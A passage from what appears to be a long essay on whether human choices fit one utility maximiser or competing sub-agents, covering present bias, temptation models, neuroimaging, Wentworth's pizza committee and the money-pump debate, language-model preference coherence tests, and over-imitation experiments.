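Voting doesn't solve the problem either, because a group that votes can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If people's sub-agents voted, we might expect such cycles in experiments. The Californian students who divided budgets among three accounts showed almost no cycles beyond direct contradictions between pairs of choices. This is some evidence against voting among sub-agents, although the students' choices involved risk rather than waiting.

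Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that inconsistency is not inevitable, because the proof assumes that the group judges future rewards in the same way at every date. They show that a group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities is time-consistent if member i's weight at date τ is proportional to

wᵢ(0) × δᵢ^τ,

where wᵢ(0) is the member's starting weight and δᵢ is the member's discount factor. By period three, the impatient sub-agent's share of the influence has fallen from 50 to about 15 per cent. The pair then values 13 next period at 13 × (0.146 × 0.5 + 0.854 × 0.9) ≈ 10.9 and waits for it, as planned.

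They give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance equally at age 60. Ada spends most of her half in ten years while Bertha saves. If a planner then divided the remaining money equally, Ada would receive some of what Bertha had saved. Most people would hold Ada to the original division, and a planner who does so is time-consistent.

If the weights changed within a person, the impatient sub-agent would lose influence because its preferences had prevailed earlier. Some people may reason like that, such as someone who decides to be careful after an expensive holiday. But indulging a craving one month does not generally make it fade for good. The impatient side also seems to have kept some influence in the workers who planned to copy Greek letters and then cut the day's share. The model with fixed weights is therefore probably closer to how people behave, even if changing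 weights would be fairer to the patient side.

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to choose on behalf of groups whose members discounted the future at different rates. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that nobody chose again at a later date. By Halevy's distinction, the results therefore show that the planners were less impatient when outcomes were further away, but not that they would have changed their minds later.

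### Temptation without separate selves

In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in which a person has one self, with stable preferences, and wants to avoid temptation. She ranks menus, which are sets of options she may face later. Bénabou and Pycia explain in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* that the model assumes her ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies versions of continuity and independence. It adds one new condition, set betweenness: if she finds menu A at least as good as menu B, she finds the combined menu no better than A and no worse than B.

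An ordinary utility maximiser never minds a larger menu. Set betweenness allows the larger menu to be worse, because resisting an option can be unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when two functions, u and v, give every menu A the value

U(A) = max(u + v) − max v,

where each maximum is over the options in A. The function u gives an option's value when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is.

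Suppose saving has a u of 10 and a v of 1, while spending has a u of 4 and a v of 5. With both options available, the saver saves, because 10 + 1 is greater than 4 + 5. The menu is worth 11 − 5 = 6 to her. If she could only save, her menu would be worth 10. Having to resist temptation lowers the menu's value by 4 units, so she would pay to remove the option to spend even though she never takes it.

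Bénabou and Pycia show that a conflict between a planner and a doer can produce the same ranking of menus. The doer cares only about v and the planner about u + v. Each puts effort into getting its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In the example, the doer would gain 5 − 1 = 4 from spending and the planner would gain 11 − 9 = 2 from saving, so the doer puts in twice as much effort and wins two times out of three.

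Before the contest, the saver judges her prospects by u alone. She expects 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 6, the same value as in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The loss of 4 units, which in their model comes from the strain of resisting, now comes from the risk of giving in. Bénabou and Pycia prove that the two values are equal for every menu in this two-period setting. This equality depends on leaving the effort of the contest out of the saver's welfare, and the menu would be worth less than 6 if she also minded the struggle itself.

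Because of this equivalence, we cannot tell from the menus the saver picks in advance whether she has one self or two. A locked savings account would appeal to her equally in either case. Embrey finds that most models in which one self restricts or restrains another also have a single-self version that responds in the same way, and *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* acknowledges that its basic version satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions.

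But the two accounts differ about what happens once temptation arrives. Gul and Pesendorfer's saver always saves, whereas Bénabou and Pycia's usually spends. Bénabou and Pycia also extend their model so that a cue, such as a shop window, can make the doer's effort more effective. If the cue doubles that effectiveness, the saver's odds of giving in rise from 2:1 to 4:1, even though the options are the same. A single-self theorist could add cues to v or let v vary at random, so these observations would show which model needed fewer additions but would not settle the matter for good.

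The single-self model also drops part of the original claim about utility, since this saver pays just to remove an option. She still maximises something stable, but it ranks menus, and the value of saving depends on what else she could have done. Her u and v have predictive content if we can estimate them from some menus and use them to predict her choices from others. This is a fair defence of maximisation, but it still assumes the conflict that the sub-agent description was meant to explain.

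### What brain scans add

Brain measurements might separate the accounts if choices over menus cannot. In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned 14 students while they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. In some choices the earlier certificate was available that day, and in others both were at least two weeks away. Several areas associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when a certificate was available that day. Areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay. These prefrontal and parietal areas were relatively more active when students chose the later certificate over one available that day.

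McClure and colleagues concluded that people have two valuation systems, an impatient one corresponding to beta in the beta-delta formula and a patient one corresponding to delta. But a brain area that simply tracked value, at any delay, would have produced the same pattern. People value immediate rewards more highly, so choices that include one also offer more value.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher avoided this problem in a 2007 experiment. Participants repeatedly chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of between six hours and six months. Since the immediate option never changed, any change in brain activity from choice to choice had to come from the delayed one. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted, and looked for brain activity that followed the same curve. They found it in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal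 cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, much the same areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system. Activity in these areas fell no more steeply with delay than the person's choices implied. It should have fallen more steeply if the areas responded mainly to immediate rewards.

Later experiments have mostly supported a single valuation signal that other processes can influence. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters' brains as they chose foods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people wanted a food, whether or not they showed self-control. In people who controlled themselves well, this activity reflected health as well as taste, and an area of the lateral prefrontal cortex appeared to be responsible for the difference. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues tested the role of the lateral prefrontal cortex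 more directly by disrupting it with magnetic pulses. Disrupting the left side made people choose immediate rewards more often, but they did not rate those rewards as more attractive.

Figner's result is the most informative of these because it comes from an intervention, which shows cause and effect, rather than from a scan, which shows only correlation. It fits a self that restrains an impulse better than it fits two valuers whose valuations are averaged, since disrupting the patient valuer should have changed the ratings too. But a single signal does not rule out sub-agents, because the averaged weights in the earlier table (0.70, 0.53 and so on) would also appear as one signal if a scanner measured them after the two sub-agents' valuations had been combined. The scans are therefore evidence against two separate systems in the places where McClure and colleagues found them, but they do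 not show how the brain arrives at its single value.

### Whether enough selves can explain anything

In 2002, Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler made precise the worry that a theorist who keeps adding sub-agents can explain anything. They considered a person who picks one option from every possible menu, and asked how many rankings it would take to explain her choices if a different ranking could apply to each menu. One ranking per option is enough, because whenever she picks the salad, a ranking with salad at the top explains her choice. They proved that one fewer than the number of options is always enough, and that when there are many options, almost all possible patterns of choice need that many. An explanation of this kind is therefore informative only if it uses far fewer rankings than there are options, such as two or three.

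We could be stricter and require every sub-agent to take part in every decision, with a fixed rule for combining their utilities. Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen found that models of this kind can still explain any choices if the number of sub-agents is unlimited. They also counted how often a person's choices depart from those of a single maximiser. Under certain conditions on the rule, five sub-agents for each departure are almost always enough to explain the choices.

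In *Decreasing Impatience*, Chambers, Echenique and Miller prove that combining exponential discounters in a suitable way can produce any discount function in which impatience falls with delay. Choices over time that fit such a function are therefore not evidence for any particular set of sub-agents.

The model with two sub-agents and fixed weights is much more restrictive. It predicts that the pair becomes more patient, never less, as both rewards move further away. Someone who planned to do ten tasks today and then did twelve would contradict it, unless she had learned something. Yet sizeable minorities in the Greek-letter experiment and in Halevy's became more patient as the date approached. Some of this must be due to noise or a free afternoon, but the model doesn't explain it. Adding a third, unusually diligent sub-agent to account for these people would mean the theory rules out fewer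 outcomes.

Even restricted models make strong assumptions about what the sub-agents know. Embrey notes that in most of them the deliberative self is fully aware of the impulsive one and responds to it optimally, which is hard to reconcile with gym members who predicted more than twice as many visits as they made. Embrey prefers models in which the deliberative self sometimes fails to take part, with a probability that depends on the person and the situation. Such models can describe someone who eats a biscuit without considering whether to. But because this probability can be adjusted for each situation, they need independent evidence about when people act without thinking.

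### Disagreeing with oneself or predicting badly

Broken plans do not always come from impatience. Hunger, craving and tiredness also change what people want, and a person may plan badly because she doesn't foresee how she will feel. Economists call this projection bias. A person with projection bias predicts that her future utility will be

(1 − α) × (her actual future utility) + α × (what it would be if she felt as she does now).

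If a smoker values a cigarette at $10 when craving one and $2 just after smoking, and α is 0.25, then just after smoking she predicts that she will value a cigarette at $8 the next time she craves one. She has one utility function, which depends on her state, and she mispredicts its future values.

Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, argue that researchers have been too quick to infer such mistakes. One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack for the following week. Workers who were full when they chose and hungry when they ate, or the reverse, changed their choices more often than those who were in the same state both times. Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the workers had projected their current appetite onto the future. But a worker who had just eaten may have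 known that she would want chocolate, and ordered an apple because she disapproved of eating chocolate.

An experiment with smokers gives some support to this second reading. Participants named the smallest payment for which they would delay smoking by five minutes at a later session, after at least 12 hours without nicotine. People who had recently smoked asked for less than people who were already craving a cigarette, and raised their price by more at that later session. Yet they predicted the strength of their future urge about as well as the other group did. Krügel and Uhl suggest that they understood the craving and didn't want to give in to it. This is plausible, though someone can correctly predict a strong urge and still underestimate what she would pay to relieve it.

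Economists who diagnose present bias usually treat the earlier plan as what the person really wants, while those who diagnose projection bias usually favour the later choice. The same behaviour often fits both diagnoses, so Krügel and Uhl warn that an adviser could justify almost any intervention by picking the convenient one. They recommend treating the person as several selves with conflicting preferences, none of them the true self, and leaving her to manage the conflict.

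Their criticism of the evidence is stronger than their alternative. The snack and smoking experiments never let participants make their first choice binding. That option would have helped to separate disapproval from misprediction, because someone who thinks she is merely predicting her own wishes has no reason to bind herself. But the lack of this test does not favour several selves over one self who predicts badly. The gym study suggests that both disapproval and misprediction occur, since members overestimated how often they would go and were also willing to pay to go more often.

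Experience should also help to distinguish mistakes from real disagreement between a person's states. Krügel and Uhl point out that if a person orders a warm coat on every cold day and returns it on the next mild one, explaining this as a mistake requires that she keep forgetting her earlier mistakes. If she repeats the pattern for years, real disagreement becomes the more likely explanation. In their own experiment on getting up early, people disagreed with themselves about the value of morning sleep depending on whether they were rested, and the passage of time alone could not explain the disagreement.

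### Why a mind might contain conflicting parts

Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger argued in 2006 that natural selection need not remove internal conflict, even though such conflict looks wasteful. They modelled a brain as a decision-making system with limited computing capacity and found that the best system of a given size can consist of parts that act as if they had different goals and work against each other, even though the whole system serves a single purpose. A small part may be able to pursue food reasonably well but unable to work out what is best for the animal overall, while another part avoids danger. Conflict between them can then be a side effect of making good decisions with limited computing capacity.

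Zack Dulberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with computer simulations of learning agents. Each agent had to move around a simple world and keep several bodily needs, comparable to hunger and thirst, close to their ideal levels. Some agents learned from a single score that combined all the needs. Others had a separate sub-agent for each need and chose the action with the highest total value across the sub-agents. The divided agents coped better when the world changed and when the number of needs grew. They also explored without special instructions, because they went to new places as their most urgent need changed.

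These results remove one objection to sub-agents, but they offer little support for a planner and a doer. The simulated sub-agents differed in what they needed, but were not designed to differ in patience. A person built this way would feel torn between eating and sleeping, but could still discount the future exponentially and so never break a plan to save.

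## The pizza committee: incomplete preferences and the coherence argument

The simulated sub-agents in Dulberg's study settled each decision by adding up their values. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a different model in 2019, in which the person changes nothing unless all the sub-agents agree. The model came out of a dispute about whether an agent has to maximise utility to avoid exploitation.

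### The money pump

The coherence argument gives a reason to expect utility maximisation even before we look at any evidence. Its premise is that anyone whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes make trades that leave her with less of what she wants. If evolution, competition or training eliminates agents who do this, the survivors should behave like utility maximisers. People mostly use the argument to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave, but they sometimes apply it to humans too. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales calls it the EU argument, after expected utility.

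The coherence argument works best against circular preferences. Suppose a person prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, anchovy to pepperoni, and mushroom to anchovy, each by enough to pay 10 cents for the exchange. She starts with mushroom, pays 10 cents for pepperoni, 10 more for anchovy, and 10 more to get mushroom back. She is now 30 cents poorer with the same pizza, and a trader could repeat the sequence until her money ran out. Philosophers call this a money pump.

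Ordinary purchases can contain a money pump too. The person in the GARP example paid 10 for the basket (2, 4) at one set of prices and 10 for (4, 2) at another, although each time the other basket cost only 8. If the two sets of prices alternated, a trader could buy each basket when it was cheap and sell it to her when it was expensive, making 4 on every 20 she spent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) cites a theorem that a set of purchases contains no money pump exactly when, for some well-behaved function U, each purchase maximises U(x) − p·x, the value of the goods minus their cost.

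This condition is stricter than GARP. Suppose someone buys one loaf when bread costs $1 a loaf and, after a pay rise, two loaves when it costs $2 a loaf. She satisfies GARP, but a trader who bought the two loaves at $1 each and the single loaf at $2 would spend $4, and could sell them to her for the $5 she paid in total. An ordinary utility maximiser can therefore fail this test, so being open to a money pump does not prove that someone has no utility function.

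### An agent that keeps what it has

Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that the converse also fails, because an agent can lack a utility function and still be impossible to money-pump. His agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers mushroom and pepperoni together to either alone. It won't trade mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started.

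The agent is not indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom. An indifferent person would trade pepperoni for mushroom plus a cent, but we can suppose that this agent would refuse. It prefers mushroom plus a cent to mushroom alone, but will not trade pepperoni for either of them, or either of them for pepperoni. If we treat "no preference" as equal utility, pepperoni must have the same utility as both mushroom options, which is impossible because mushroom plus a cent has a higher utility than mushroom alone. The agent's preferences are incomplete. Some philosophers, including Bradley (2015) in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, hold that rationality does not require completeness.

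Wentworth represents this agent as a committee of two sub-agents, one of whom cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom.

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni sub-agent | Utility for the mushroom sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each sub-agent approves any trade that doesn't lower its utility. Both sub-agents approve any move away from cheese, and any move from a single topping to pepperoni and mushroom together. The pepperoni sub-agent vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom sub-agent vetoes the reverse.

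A committee of this kind exists for any preferences without circles, as long as the number of options is finite. To construct one, we draw an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. We then give each option a list of numbers, one for each sub-agent, so that an arrow leads from A to B exactly when B is at least as high as A for every sub-agent and higher for at least one. The smallest number of sub-agents that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is 1 for someone who ranks all the options in a single list and 2 for the pizza agent. If we add a third topping that the agent will not trade for the others, there are eight possible pizzas and the committee needs three members.

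However, a person's preferences do not always determine who the committee's members are. Imagine a collector who owns one of ten paintings and would not swap any of the ten for another. Two sub-agents could represent her preferences if one ranked the paintings alphabetically by title, the other ranked them in reverse, and each could veto any swap. We would not infer from this that part of her cares about alphabetical order. Wentworth's result therefore shows that we can describe such people as committees, but not that they contain actual sub-agents.

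The committee behaves oddly when outcomes are uncertain, a case Wentworth left aside. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, each of which values an uncertain option at its expected utility. Suppose a person's present job scores 1 for each of two sub-agents, a job abroad scores 3 and 0, and a job near her parents scores 0 and 3. The committee turns down both new jobs. But it accepts a coin toss between them, because the toss has an expected score of 1.5 for each sub-agent. It does so even though it prefers neither possible result to the present job. The paper proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, we must give up either the independence axiom or a plausible principle that forbids choices like this one.

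### Markets, journeys and people

Wentworth's main example of a committee is a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, because traders quickly take any free profit, but a market generally has no utility function of its own. Suppose two investors have $100 between them. One always keeps three quarters of her wealth in shares, and the other keeps one quarter. If the first investor owns $80, the market as a whole holds $65 in shares, and if she owns $20, it holds $35, even at identical prices. The market's demand for shares therefore depends on how wealth is divided, which depends on the market's history. The market also has no preference between the two distributions of wealth, because neither investor would agree to hand money to the other.

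A single person's preferences can depend on history in the same way. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. To represent this, he splits New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller cannot get from one of these states to the other, so she needs no preference between them. A committee's missing preferences allow this kind of path dependence.

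Splitting states in this way also made Jack's circular preferences consistent earlier, and it has the same problem here. If a state can include a person's whole history, even the woman who paid 30 cents to get her own pizza back would count as consistent. The committee model therefore rules out some behaviour only if the hidden state is something specific that we could measure, such as the distribution of wealth in a market.

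Wentworth conjectured that human behaviour approximates a committee of utility maximisers in most situations. He reasoned that people's choices look highly path-dependent, and that the pressures that make a system hard to exploit don't generally remove path dependence. If we could scan a whole human brain and work out its preferences, he would bet on finding several negotiating optimisers rather than one.

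### Whether any theorem rules out incomplete preferences

In early 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems cited by supporters of the coherence argument proves its premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern exploitation, and it assumes completeness. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but these losses come from betting on inconsistent probabilities, so the arguments constrain a person's beliefs but not her preferences.

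The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that an agent who avoids dominated strategies acts as if maximising expected utility, but only if the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. A strategy is dominated if an alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given the most extensive ones. He first offers a money pump against incomplete preferences, then uses completeness to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence. If the first pump fails, the later arguments lose support for one of their premises.

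The money pump against incomplete preferences needs three options, such as a whole pepperoni pizza, the same pizza with a slice missing, and a mushroom pizza that the agent cannot rank against either. The agent trades the whole pepperoni pizza for the mushroom one, then trades the mushroom one for the pepperoni pizza with the missing slice, and ends up with less than it had. Its preferences permit both trades but require neither, whereas the person with circular preferences wanted every trade she made.

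Wentworth's committee would refuse the first trade. Thornley suggested a different policy of never settling for something worse than an option already turned down. An agent following this policy might take the mushroom pizza, but would then keep it. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, so this pump gives the agent no reason to make its preferences complete.

### Contracts between sub-agents

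In June 2023 Wentworth retracted his claim. He and David Lorell explained in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee with vetoes may never lose by trading but still passes up gains. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

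John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only moves available, they are stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. They can do better if, before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up one veto.

The terms depend on how often each offer comes. Suppose on a quarter of evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the rest they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes entirely, David would be worse off because he would lose his anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising.

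| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.50 | 2.75 |

In the last row they have anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom. Both gain.

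Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract exists whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, meaning that the agent prefers B to A but cannot rank either against some third option C. The contract shifts probability from A to B and leaves the probability of C unchanged. If preferences are incomplete but not strongly so, we can give unranked options the same utility, provided we let the agent keep its current option when two options tie. The preferences over the four pizzas in Wentworth's original example are incomplete in this weaker sense, and the extra cent made them strongly incomplete. A committee that keeps signing contracts until no more gains are available will therefore eventually act like a single utility maximiser.

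Wentworth and Lorell themselves list several gaps in the argument. Their sub-agents think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer when they trade. That makes sense if a designer or evolution sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, but it is strange behaviour for a single agent. If the sub-agents disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both will accept. Commenters added that a contract's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits, and that bargaining may break down over irreversible choices, such as which of two castaways takes the only place in a boat.

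Sub-agents within a person also have trouble enforcing agreements. John can hold David to a signed agreement, but a person's patient side can't go to court to enforce a deal with the other sub-agents. The nearest thing to a contract is Ainslie's bargain between successive selves, which holds only while each choice sets a strong enough precedent.

### Looking ahead instead of vetoing

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the missed gains come from the veto rule, and that agents with incomplete preferences can follow better rules. He proposed one called Caprice, under which an agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent picks arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David know they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy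 for pepperoni, the rule forbids them to stay with mushroom. They get the benefit of the contract without signing one, and still have no settled preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

An agent that cannot foresee the second trade will miss out on the pepperoni. Thornley argued that such an agent does not know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Even a far-sighted designer may have no reason to complete the agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. The designer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, and the same probability that choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. The probability that the agent misses an improvement on whatever it chose is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is.

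Wentworth answered that real agents are often far-sighted without knowing which trades will come. Thornley extended his rule to cover this case. Suppose John and David have mushroom, someone offers anchovy, and there is a probability q that they can later swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If they plan to make both trades, John's expected utility is 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q and David's is 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q. With mushroom they have 2 and 1. When q is above one half, both do better with the plan, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom. When q is below one half, the plan is worse for John but better for David, so the rule allows either choice, and neither is dominated.

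*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which Sami Petersen published in August 2023, proves a more general result. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by accident. He builds on a rule of Bradley's that discards every option worse than another, then any option the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies a version of this rule to whole plans and excludes any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent who follows the rule by reasoning backwards from the possible outcomes is opportunistic, even under uncertainty.

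Such an agent may still end up with complete preferences, because each choice commits it a little further. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will do, but both choices were open to it at the start. Wentworth objected that the mule's preferences are then just completed at the start, when it picks a plan, and that from then on it behaves as if it had always preferred hay. He argued that this later behaviour is what matters for Thornley's aim of using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people switch them off.

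Petersen's distinction still makes an observable difference when we describe people. A single mule's walk to the hay is consistent with either complete or incomplete preferences. But if we repeated the experiment with many mules whose preferences were incomplete, some would go each way, and adding a handful of hay to the bale might not change the proportions much. Indifferent mules would all walk to the larger bale.

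Petersen also considers agents that discover new options as they go. Earlier choices can then settle some later ones. But if options fall into separate classes, with all options comparable within a class and none comparable across classes, he shows that the best option in each class always remains open. The pizzas don't meet this condition, because mushroom and pepperoni are each comparable with cheese but not with each other.

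Thornley and Petersen seem to be right that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated choices. That is enough to refute the claim that every agent must maximise utility or suffer losses. It gives less support to Wentworth's conjecture about people, because his committee decides by veto, and he and Lorell showed that committees with vetoes pass up gains.

### Whether people decide by veto

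A committee with vetoes sticks with the status quo. This fits the way people are often reluctant to swap something they own for something of similar value, but a single agent who minds losses more than she enjoys gains would be reluctant too. People also often have to choose when there is no status quo to keep, as when they pick a flat from ten advertisements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure that explains various findings about such choices. A person first narrows the options to those that no other option beats, then picks one using a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. This allows for incomplete preferences without giving anyone a veto. The contradictory choices in the budget experiments are compatible with this procedure, though they could also be mistakes.

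The veto rule does worse on choices over time. Consider again the two discounters whose averaged valuations produced a preference reversal. One does not discount at all, and the other discounts by 20 per cent a day. Suppose they have a claim to $110 on day 31 and someone offers them $100 on day 30 instead. The patient one vetoes the exchange, both today and on day 30. If they start with the $100, the impatient one vetoes exchanging it for the $110, because it values $110 a day later at only $88. The veto rule therefore predicts that they keep whichever claim they start with and stick to their plans, whereas averaging their valuations predicts that they break them.

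The participants who copied Greek letters did change their plans, putting off part of the work due that day. If the status quo was doing no work, the lazy sub-agent could have vetoed the task, but then it should have vetoed all of it. And a theorist who chooses the status quo after seeing the result can explain any outcome. Demand for commitment is also hard to explain with a committee, because an impatient sub-agent with a veto would presumably have stopped clients in the Philippines from opening locked savings accounts.

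One commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggested that unanimity might suit a unified mind, while people who act against their better judgement look more like groups of sub-agents in a tug-of-war. Another replied that only sub-agents strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree to it. This version is more realistic, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies which sub-agents are strong enough, and when.

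People are also sometimes easy to pump, unlike the agents in the model, whom nobody can pump. Suppose the person in the earlier example, with a beta of 0.7, is naive and has a claim to $100 on day 30. Today she prefers $110 on day 31, so she will pay $1 to exchange her claim. On day 30 she prefers the immediate $100, so she will pay another $1 to change back. She ends up with her original claim and $2 less. A sophisticated person would foresee the second trade and refuse the first. But most people are only partly sophisticated, and the gym members who paid for visits they never made were losing money in a broadly similar way.

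We could still represent this person as a committee by making the date part of each state. She can never return to day 0, so her preferences would contain no circle. But she would still lose her $2. The absence of circles protects people from money pumps only if the states leave out details like the date, and without those details, present-biased people are not consistent enough for Wentworth's theorem to apply.

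Tests of whether language models choose coherently have had mixed results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found preference circles in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes for the largest models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also found fewer circles in more capable models when the models had to answer the question they chose. But when Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, improved an option step by step, models were at least as likely to choose it after each improvement in only about 60 per cent of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that promising models the outcomes they preferred did not improve their work.

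## Copying actions and plans: a puzzle box in a zoo and the choice of a college

A utility maximiser and Wentworth's committee both decide by comparing the outcomes of their options, but someone who copies another person can act without comparing anything. When the copied act works, copying looks the same as good judgement, so psychologists study what people do when part of a demonstration is visibly useless.

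### Useless steps

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. Some of the steps did nothing to release the reward. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children copied these steps. When the box was transparent, which made it visible that the steps had no effect, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept copying them.

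Psychologists call this over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) reports that later experiments found it in adults and in several cultures, but not in other apes. The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. In *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, Sauciuc and Persson (2023) dispute a radical divide between human and ape psychology, including in imitation. They note that upbringing affects how apes do in some social tasks, such as following a pointing finger.

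Adults in a laboratory may copy useless steps because they think the experimenter wants them to. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016, *Social Learning in the Real-World*) placed a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor walked up to the box. She slid some bolts out of the top with a magnetic stick, pushed the stick into the hole they had covered, and struck it several times against a false ceiling. None of this helped her reach the reward. Then she moved a small door at the front, used the stick to pull out a note that began "Congratulations!", laughed, put everything back and walked away.

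Of the 100 people who got the note out after watching the researcher, 84 copied at least some of the useless steps, and most copied all of them. Of the 121 who got it out without seeing anyone use the box, only 18 performed any of those steps. The participants were between 4 and 62 years old, and adults copied about as much as children. The researcher sometimes pushed the bolts from behind and sometimes dragged them from the front, and 78 of the 84 used the method they had seen. When the researchers questioned the participants afterwards, nobody had suspected an experiment.

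Whiten and colleagues recorded only people who succeeded, so we don't know how many gave up. That number matters because copying everything was sure to get the note, and working out the box alone may have been less reliable. Still, 103 people found the direct method without help, so the box can't have been very difficult.

### Why people copy them

Researchers have proposed several explanations. People may wrongly believe the steps are necessary. They may think this is how one ought to use the box, as some preschoolers apparently thought when they protested at a puppet that skipped the useless steps. They may want to be like the demonstrator or to please her. Or they may follow an easy rule, which Whiten calls "copy-all, refine later", because most things people do on purpose have some point.

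A utility maximiser could copy for any of these reasons. She could have a false belief about the box, or her utility function could include customs or other people's approval. Copying every step may even be the best policy for someone who wants only the reward. Suppose the puzzling steps take 10 seconds, and leaving out a necessary one wastes a minute. Copying them is then worthwhile if the chance that they matter is more than one in six. Someone who looks carefully at a transparent box should put the chance lower than that, but looking carefully also takes time.

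The zoo experiment suggests that visitors followed a low-effort rule of copying rather than a wish to please, because the demonstrator had taught nobody anything and had already left. Whiten and colleagues also doubt that visitors were following a norm, since they had seen only one stranger use the box once. I find this less convincing as evidence against every kind of norm, because visitors may assume that there is a proper way to play a game.

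Schleihauf and Hoehl tested whether children copy useless steps because they want to be like the demonstrator. Five-year-olds sat drawing with three adults, one of whom tore up another's picture. The third adult comforted the victim and gave her a new picture to colour. Then either the culprit or the helper showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, including useless steps such as clapping and pushing a lever, and left the child to try it alone. The children copied the useless steps as much from the culprit as from the helper. Next, the other adult demonstrated the direct method. Copying then fell in both groups. Only the children who had seen the helper perform the useless steps still used them more than children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children first copy without much thought, and that social motives start to matter once they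 know there is another way.

Adults can also copy more selectively than those at the zoo did. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed 31 students four demonstrations, three with five useless actions and the other with none. Students who saw four different demonstrators copied an average of 3.2 useless actions, and those who saw two copied 2.4. An experimenter then pretended the session was over and asked the students to check whether a second box, for the next participant, contained its reward. With that box, the averages fell to 0.5 and 0.1.

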